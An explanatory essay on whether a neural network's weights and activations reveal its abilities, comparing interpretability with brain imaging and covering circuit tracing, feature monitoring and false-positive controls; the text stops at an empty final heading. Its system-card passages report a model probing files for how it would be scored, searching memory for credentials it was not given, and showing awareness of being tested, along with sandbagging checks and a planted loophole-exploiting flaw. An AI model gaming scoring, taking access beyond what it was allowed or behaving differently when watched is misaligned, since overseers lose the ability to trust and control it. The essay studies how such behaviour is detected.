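# What a neural network's weights reveal about its abilities, and how far the comparison with brain scans holds

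## Weights, activations and what a brain scan measures

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights or parameters. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers over a huge number of examples until the network does its task well. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks trained to predict text. Anyone with a copy of such a model can print out all its weights, but nothing comparable is possible with a person's brain.

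Because of that access, some researchers hope that an expert could look inside a model, much as a doctor looks at a brain scan, and find out what it can do, including things its developers never thought to test. Sceptics reply that brain scans reveal rather little about what a person can do, or that only tests reveal abilities. The comparison comes naturally because mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from the inside, borrows many of its methods and much of its vocabulary from neuroscience. How well the comparison holds depends on what the weights are and what a scanner measures.

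### How a network turns input into output

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin's slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, and a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 turns this into 0.70. Training sets both the weights and the biases, and people usually mean both when they speak of a model's weights.

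Units are arranged in layers, and every unit in a layer receives the same inputs. The layer's weights therefore fit into a matrix, a table of numbers with one row per unit, and a single matrix multiplication gives all the weighted sums. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, give a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and its job is to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its fixed function is relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The whole network is:

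h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

Here are the forward passes for all four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2·h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first layer's weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and its biases are 0 and −1. The output unit has the weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. These nine parameters are the same in every row of the table, but the activations h₁ and h₂ depend on the input.

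Without relu, the network can't perform the task with any choice of weights. However many layers it had, its output would be a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c for some fixed a, b and c. With any formula of that form, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the task requires sums of 0 and 2 respectively. The formula of this form with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input.

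Small changes to the weights can matter just as much. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, so the same units with the same connections now compute "at least one of the two".

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose their nine numbers by hand, and they warn that training would usually not produce such clean integers. The training examples specify only what the output should be, so the learning procedure determines what h₁ and h₂ stand for.

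### The same arithmetic with trillions of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its layers then do the kind of arithmetic shown above, along with an operation called attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens. The network finally produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

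A language model starts training with random parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. It guesses the next word of some text, and after each guess a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese language model, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Reading the parameters out at one per second would take about 89,000 years. The model sends each token through 16 of 896 sub-networks, so only about 104 billion parameters are used to process any one token. The company put the complete weights online for anyone to download on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

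The list of numbers that makes up a network's parameters is no use without the architecture, the plan of which number multiplies what. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, likens the parameters to a compiled computer program and the architecture to the machine that runs it.

### What a model can do, does, and tends to do

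"What a model can do" needs some care, because people slide easily between abilities, behaviour and tendencies.

A capability, or ability, is something a model can do given some feasible prompt, set of tools and computing budget, whether or not it does it by default. The definition includes these conditions because the same weights can perform differently when they change. For example, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 43.5 on HLE-Full, a set of very hard exam questions, without tools and 56.0 with them, using identical weights.

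Behaviour is what a model does on a given occasion. When Moonshot ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an in-house coding benchmark that includes some cybersecurity tasks, the model refused 3 of the 80 tasks. Those refusals are behaviour, and they don't show whether GPT-5.5 could have done the three tasks.

A propensity is a model's tendency to act in a certain way across many occasions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of an AI system with strong communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate, which will probably do worse at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. A later paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. On benchmarks for traits such as risk aversion, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently,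 in predictable ways. A test score therefore reflects both capability and propensity.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the philosophers Harding and Sharadin's definition: a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The framework also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. Reliable success is good evidence of competence, at least if the answers haven't leaked into the training data, but failure may only mean that the prompt was poor or that the model wasn't "trying". Researchers call drawing out an ability "elicitation". Looking inside the model is appealing because competence may be visible there even when performance is missing.

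### What the instruments measure in a brain

Several quite different instruments go by the name of brain scan.

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the brain's anatomy. It divides the head into small blocks, called voxels, and gives each one a single grey value, which is an average over the tissue inside. Voxels in standard studies measure around 1 to 2 millimetres, according to *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain*. *Magnetoencephalography* explains that researchers can use these images to work out the volume of grey matter in a region, the thickness of the cortex and, with a variant of the technique, the condition of the long fibre tracts. Individual neurons are far too small to show up. Logothetis, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), puts the density of the human cortex at 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so even a fine voxel averages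 over tens of thousands of cells.

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in the blood. Working neurons use energy, and the flow and oxygen content of the blood around them change in response. The scanner can detect this change because oxygen-rich blood differs magnetically from deoxygenated blood. The response comes a few seconds after the neural event and is typically about 3 seconds wide, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. *Functional Imaging of Autonomic Regulation* gives about 2 seconds as the usual time to image the whole brain, with voxels of 2.5 × 2.5 × 3.5 millimetres. Scanners from 2015 onwards can do it in 0.7 seconds, but going much faster gains little because the blood takes seconds to react.

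At the density Logothetis gives, a voxel of that size holds roughly half a million neurons, which all share one reading. Older studies used larger voxels, averaging 55 cubic millimetres in the 300 most-cited ones. Logothetis states that such a voxel contains 5.5 million neurons, but the density in the same article implies between 1.1 and 1.7 million. The higher figure looks like a slip. The full depth of cortex under a square millimetre of surface contains up to 100,000 neurons, and treating that as the count for a cubic millimetre gives 5.5 million.

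The blood response measured in a brain scan mostly reflects the input that reaches a region and the processing within it, and much less the output that leaves it. Logothetis describes experiments on monkeys in which the response stayed at full strength in places where the neurons had stopped firing altogether.

A connectome is the complete map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. It resolves single cells, which no MRI scanner does, but it records wiring and not activity. In the strict sense, it also leaves out how strong each connection is. Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) write in *Visualizing Weights* that, in neural network terms, a connectome shows which weights are not zero, and that finding out whether each connection excites or inhibits, and by how much, would be a significant further step. In the nine-number network, changing the strength of one connection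 from −2 to −1 changes what the network computes from "exactly one of the two" to "at least one of the two", but leaves the connectome the same.

### Two comparisons under one name

A network's weights are most like a connectome that also gives the sign and strength of every connection. Its activations are like a recording of brain activity, but a far better one than fMRI provides. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out that researchers can record every unit in a network without noise, for as many inputs as they like, and can return later to find the same units unchanged. Quanta Magazine compares having both kinds of data to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on each neuron.

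| | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Structural MRI: one grey value per block of about 1–2 mm. Connectome: which neurons connect to which | Weights: the sign and strength of every connection |
| Activity | fMRI: one blood-oxygen reading per voxel, about every 2 seconds | Activations: the value of every unit, for any input one chooses to run |

Neither match is exact. A living brain keeps changing its connections, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Engineers also wrote the rule that turns an artificial unit's inputs into an activation, so researchers don't have to discover it.

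Someone who proposes to "scan" a model could mean inspecting its weights or recording its activations. The weights are a file on a disk, and one can inspect them without running the model. Activations exist only during a forward pass, so the investigator has to choose an input first, and the recording depends on that choice. The small network has four possible inputs. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows some 25 billion two-token inputs, and it accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

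The distinction between weights and activations also applies to evidence from neuroscience. The weaknesses of fMRI are in how it records brain activity. Most of them don't affect recordings of a network's activations, and they have little bearing on what a complete set of weights could reveal. What biologists have managed to predict from connectomes is a closer precedent for weights.

The weights of the nine-parameter network are enough to show, without running it, that h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, that h₂ stays at 0 unless both are, and that the −2 then cancels the count. Olah holds that larger networks can in principle be understood the same way, since all their connections, weights and rules are available to reason from. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, are much less hopeful. They can list every weight and operation of a network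 that recognises images, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Yet the weights and architecture together determine what a model computes for every possible input (for a language model, the score it gives to each possible next token). The weights therefore make possible whatever the model can do with a given prompt and set of tools, even though its abilities are hard to read from them.

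## The case that a model can be read like a medical scan

Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is the best-known statement of the hope that experts could scan a model. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and co-founded it with Olah and others. He wants to be able to give a new model a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem. His list includes tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it would normally refuse), and the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole". Most of these are tendencies and only the last is directly about abilities, although Amodei also hopes that inspection could show what dangerous knowledge a model has.

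He gives two reasons for not relying on tests alone. The first is that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers are somewhat informative but not reliable. The second is that there are so many possible jailbreaks that developers can only discover them one at a time, by trying. Neither argument is directly about abilities, but a model that can deceive its testers could also hide what it can do.

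Developers would use the scan much as doctors use an MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. Amodei warns against training a model directly on the results, because a clean scan would then no longer be independent evidence that the model is sound.

Anthropic's goal, according to the essay, is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bets, more cautiously, that within five to ten years interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3 per cent of those in Sonnet.

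### Why a network should be easier to read than a brain

Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without producing a scan of this kind, but Olah argues in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that his job is much easier than theirs. He lists six advantages, including complete recordings and known connection strengths. The other four mostly concern what researchers can do with that access.

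Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light, but researchers can set any unit in an artificial network to any value, or change a single weight. Olah cites researchers who removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off particular neurons. Others made a game-playing agent unable to see one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. The second experiment is close to what a scan for abilities would need, because it tied one skill to one identifiable part of a network.

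Researchers can also construct an input to test what a unit detects. A unit that responds to pictures of dogs might detect the whole head, just an ear, or something else that tends to appear in photographs of dogs. To find out, researchers start from random noise and adjust the picture step by step to make the unit more active. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, although the methods used to keep the picture from dissolving into noise also affect the result. If only an eye appears, the unit probably detects eyes.

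Another advantage is that many image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, which is few enough for people to study one by one. The first visual area of the human cortex has some 150 million neurons. Weight reuse helps much less with the largest language models, which reuse their weights at every token but still have trillions of different ones.

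Finally, everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators describe unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and other researchers can check that claim on the same unit. Outsiders can study a commercial model this way only if the company releases the weights, as is the case for Kimi K3 but not Claude.

The car detector is also an early example of reading an algorithm from the connections between neurons. Amodei recounts that it combines signals from wheel detectors active below the car with other visual evidence. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded more generally that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying how its neurons connect.

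### A network whose algorithm researchers recovered

The most complete example is a small network that does modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

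The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a single layer and 512 neurons. It received each number as a symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Nobody gave it a method for adding, and the one it learned uses circles.

First, the network turns each number a into an angle, wa, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to a turns the angle through exactly k full circles, which leaves the cosine and sine unchanged, so the numbers wrap round at 113 automatically.

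Next, the network adds the two angles. It does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Lastly, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only if c is the right answer.

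In principle one frequency would be enough, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score 1.4.

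The researchers found this method with the Fourier transform, a procedure that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They applied it to the matrix that turns each input number into activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used just five of those. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights that lead from the neurons to the output scores, with a remainder under 0.55 per cent of the total size.

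The researchers learned that much from the weights alone. For the middle step, they also ran the network and recorded its activations, which closely followed the cosine and sine of w(a + b), as the identities require.

Patterns like these could still be by-products of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues tested them by ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what changes. They measured the effect on the network's loss, the penalty for wrong or unsure answers that training is meant to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five in the output scores cut the loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten wave directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

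The same work also produced an early sign of an ability. The network learned its training sums quickly but did badly on new ones until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new sums then jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track them throughout training. They measured the network's loss with only those frequencies kept, and its loss on the training sums with only those frequencies removed. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the first measure began to fall and the second rose, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. The network was therefore already shifting from memorised answers to the circle method. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

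An internal measurement detected the ability while it was forming, before ordinary test scores showed any sign of it. Optimists want this from a scan, but the researchers had to take apart the finished network first to know which frequencies to look for. They also say that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come. Running all 12,769 sums is enough to show whether the finished network can add, and the inspection explained how it does so.

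*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues later found networks can learn a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", for the same task, or several algorithms side by side. Someone who knows the circle method therefore can't assume that the next network uses it.

Modular multiplication looked harder to read than addition, because the Fourier transform that had worked for addition gave a dense mix of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. On a clock with 113 positions, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents: 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 on this clock. The network had used this to reduce multiplication to addition, so a transform suited to multiplication again showed a few clean frequencies in the weights. An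 optimist would conclude that weights that look illegible may just need different mathematics, though somebody has to know which mathematics to try.

### Tracing single answers in a large model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) is an Anthropic study of the company's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its neurons are hard to interpret directly because most of them respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a word that rhymes with "it".

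For a given prompt, the researchers then drew a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they treated it as a hypothesis. They tested it by suppressing or adding those features in the real model and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a chain from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, which suggests that the model did not rely only on a memorised answer. The graph also contained a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

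The researchers also found evidence that the model sometimes plans rhymes in advance when writing couplets. In a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their own choosing, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some of the planning.

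Inspecting a model's computation can correct the model's account of itself, as an example of simple addition showed. To add 36 and 59, the model computed in parallel that the sum was near 92 and that it ended in 5, then combined these results to get 95. When it was asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the 1.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active outside ordinary arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, because the journal's volume numbers count from 1959. Swapping in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Looking inside a model has the advantage of showing where it reuses a mechanism, including in tasks such as completing citations, where someone testing its addition would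 be unlikely to start.

These three cases concern abilities, though mostly ones that were already visible in the model's answers. The study of invented facts is only partly about abilities. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to say it can't answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model declined to answer. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features, it named a sport more or less at random. This changed the model's tendency to guess but left its knowledge the same.

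This also makes it harder to tell from signs of recognition whether a model can answer a question correctly. The same "known answer" features were weakly active when the model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy but, lacking the answer, wrongly credited him with a famous paper.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, and each graph covers only one prompt. The researchers therefore estimated connections between features that don't depend on the prompt, and traced how features for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" features and then into refusals. This is a step towards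 a map of the whole model, but the part they mapped concerns the model's tendency to refuse rather than its abilities.

### From case studies to routine checks

Amodei describes a trial that came closer to a medical examination. A "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong with it. His example of such a flaw is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of these used interpretability tools productively. This is decent evidence that the tools can help an investigation, but it doesn't show that they were necessary, since Amodei doesn't say how the teams would have done without them. The investigators also knew that there was a flaw to find.

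By 2026 Anthropic was using evidence from inside its most capable models and reporting it in system cards, the long documents released with new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitored the model's activations during training. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, and selected features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. Software flagged training episodes in which one of these features was unusually active, another AI system sorted them, and staff read the most worrying ones.

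In one episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for information about how its task would be scored. In another, the model lacked a tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active. Concluding from this activity that the model felt it was doing wrong is risky, as it is in neuroscience, where inferring a mental state from brain activity is called reverse inference.

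Anthropic checked some of its interpretations by changing the activations. Mythos Preview had once searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Turning this feature down made the model stop looking for credentials and continue by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model then tended to recognise the danger and refuse. The feature clearly affected the behaviour, but its label wasn't enough to predict the direction of the effect. The company also had trouble explaining how training had changed the model's behaviour, partly because the effects of individual features shifted during training.

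Anthropic reports that it never trained the model directly on these features, which is consistent with Amodei's warning, but it did sometimes fix training problems it found through the monitoring.

Researchers have more recently used internal evidence to estimate how often a model treats a situation as a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate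 how, and how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such estimates, readers can't tell how far to discount the other test results.

All of this internal evidence is about tendencies. To assess abilities, which were also on Amodei's list, Anthropic still used tests. Even to check whether Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, it had another model grade 1,000 transcripts rather than examining activations. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded from a set of evaluations that the model has abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. METR (2026), an independent organisation that assesses AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from an earlier Claude model on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance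 on a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

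## The case that scans do not show what a mind can do

Neuroscientists can watch a brain region become active and still not know what the person is using it for. Anthropic met this long-standing problem when Claude Mythos Preview emptied the files it could not delete and its feature for guilt and shame became active. Sceptics about scanning models rely heavily on the experience of neuroscientists. Some of that experience doesn't apply to neural networks, because fMRI is slow and blurred and recordings of a network are neither. But many of the mistakes in brain research lay in what researchers concluded from the images, and sharper images don't prevent such mistakes.

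### Reasoning backwards from activity

In an ordinary imaging experiment, volunteers do a task that involves a known mental process, such as reading, and researchers see which regions become more active. They learn which regions are active when the process is under way. Poldrack's article *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) describes an "epidemic" of papers that instead infer the process from the activity. If earlier studies found a region active during some process, these papers take new activity there as evidence that the process is under way. One team saw activity in the striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, while people punished cheats in an economic game, and concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team compared rats suckling their pups with rats on cocaine and concluded from activity in the same region that suckling is more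 rewarding.

This is reverse inference. As a piece of logic it is invalid, since other processes may activate the region too, but it can still be evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the amount. For a process X and activity in a region Z:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X)·P(X) / [P(Z | X)·P(X) + P(Z | not X)·P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability before seeing the scan that the process is under way. P(Z | X) is how often the region is active when the process is under way, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active otherwise. The first rate divided by the second is the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

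Poldrack examined the well-known belief that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, shows that someone is processing language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide in that area.

| | Comparisons about language | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share with region active | 19% | 8% |

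Activity in this "language area" raises the odds that language was involved by a factor of 2.3 (the Bayes factor). Someone who put the probability at 50 per cent before seeing the activity should raise it to 69 per cent, and someone who started at 10 per cent should raise it to only 20. More than half of the comparisons that activated the area had nothing to do with language.

Smaller regions were more selective, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. This gives networks an advantage over brain scans, because a researcher can examine one unit or feature at a time, though single neurons in a language model are often not selective either.

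Researchers have assigned some parts of the brain one function after another. Early work linked the anterior cingulate cortex to mental conflict, and many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict, but later work showed that physical or mental effort activates it too. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study of people's real and ideal selves, recounts this history but objects to the conclusion that all reverse inference (inferring mental states from brain activity) is invalid. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni disputes Lieberman and Eisenberger's claim that the upper part of the same region is selective for pain. Their claim rested on comparing z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that pain and activity are linked at all. Yarkoni objects that selectivity depends on the probability of pain given the activity.

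A reverse inference is more convincing when other evidence supports it. Poldrack's example is a study of moral dilemmas by Greene and colleagues, who inferred emotion from brain activity but also found that people took longer to approve of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others. Even so, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory behind the study, rejects the brain evidence because the regions involved take part in many different processes.

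The formula also applies to a feature in a language model. In an invented example, a model plans to mislead the user in 1 per cent of its runs, and a certain feature fires in 90 per cent of those runs and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 runs, the feature fires in 90 of the 100 with such planning and 495 of the 9,900 without it. So when the feature fires, the chance that the model is planning to mislead the user is 90 in 585, or 15 per cent. The Bayes factor is 18, which counts as strong evidence, but the chance is still low because such planning is so rare.

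Researchers who study networks can do more about this than Poldrack could. He searched a database of other people's experiments, while they can run the model on thousands of inputs they choose and count the feature's errors. They can also look for a second feature with the same error rates. If it fires too, and its mistakes are independent of the first feature's, the probability rises from 15 to 77 per cent.

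Researchers still need a set of runs in which they know from another source whether the process took place. This is easy to establish when the process is adding two numbers, but hard when it is planning to mislead. Poldrack had a similar difficulty with brains, because the database sorted experiments under headings as broad as "attention", "memory" and "reasoning". He thought that powerful reverse inference would require a detailed inventory of mental processes. Nobody has such an inventory for language models either, and the names people give to features are no substitute, as Anthropic's trouble with its "unsafe and risky code" feature showed.

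### A dead salmon and untrained networks

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. Sixteen of the scan's 8,064 voxels still passed a common test for activity, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

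The error came from running so many tests. An inactive voxel passes the threshold about one time in a thousand, so about eight of the salmon's voxels should pass by chance, as should about 130 of the 130,000 in a typical fMRI image. These false positives also tend to cluster, because neighbouring voxels share noise and the software smooths the image, and a cluster looks like a real finding. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

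Bennett and colleagues were criticising a habit of researchers, not the scanner. In the longer journal version, they counted how many fMRI papers from 2008 had made such corrections. The share ranged from 60 to 75 per cent across the five journals they checked, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 presenters had made them. Every major software package already included the corrections. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

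*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with an untrained network in place of the fish. The researchers took BERT, an early language model, and gave it random weights. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found patterns in its activations that went with positive or negative reviews. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, and it guessed the sentiment of the reviews better than chance.

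The correlations come from the same error as in the salmon study, and the same corrections remove them. A probe's success can be harder to dismiss. Even a network with random weights gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns come from words like "awful". The activations do contain information about the review, but the network hasn't computed anything about sentiment.

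A fair test compares the trained network with randomised copies of itself rather than with guessing. If b out of B randomised copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

Probes for sentiment on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test found no clear difference between them and probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random copies. The third test used the activations for place names in Pythia-160m, a small open model, to predict latitude and longitude. This time the researchers kept the learned lists of numbers that stand for the tokens and randomised only the layers above them. Those lists alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and about 38 per cent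 was still recoverable after a pass through the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the layers had learned some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Sparse autoencoders, the tool Anthropic used to monitor Mythos Preview, have trouble with a similar check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. To score a feature, a language model writes a description of what activates it. The language model then gets new passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

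In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every word of the input with fresh noise. Random models are very bad at predicting text, so a score that is similar for them and for trained models that can write is not a guide to what either can do.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random models stay tied to one word or a few. The usual scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Earlier work on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. One possible explanation for the overall result is that language contains many ideas that each turn up rarely, and that a random network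 passes this structure along.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or held them close to random starting values, so that it could learn much less. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether features allow precise edits to a model. The second result is a bigger problem for optimists, who tend to treat a successful edit as proof that a feature is real. It is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the loosest restriction still let a feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the autoencoder could still learn something.

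The same researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check the autoencoders' results. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so a feature for a rarely used skill is the kind that such a tool would miss.

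Still, false positives are easier to check for in networks than in brains. Researchers can easily repeat an analysis on a copy of a network with random weights, which they can't do with a volunteer's brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several controls that take a single forward pass or less, and running them would avoid many false positives. Some published work already meets a tougher standard. The California features made Claude 3.5 Haiku change its answer to "Sacramento", which a meaningless feature would be very unlikely to do.

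### Information that a network holds but does not use

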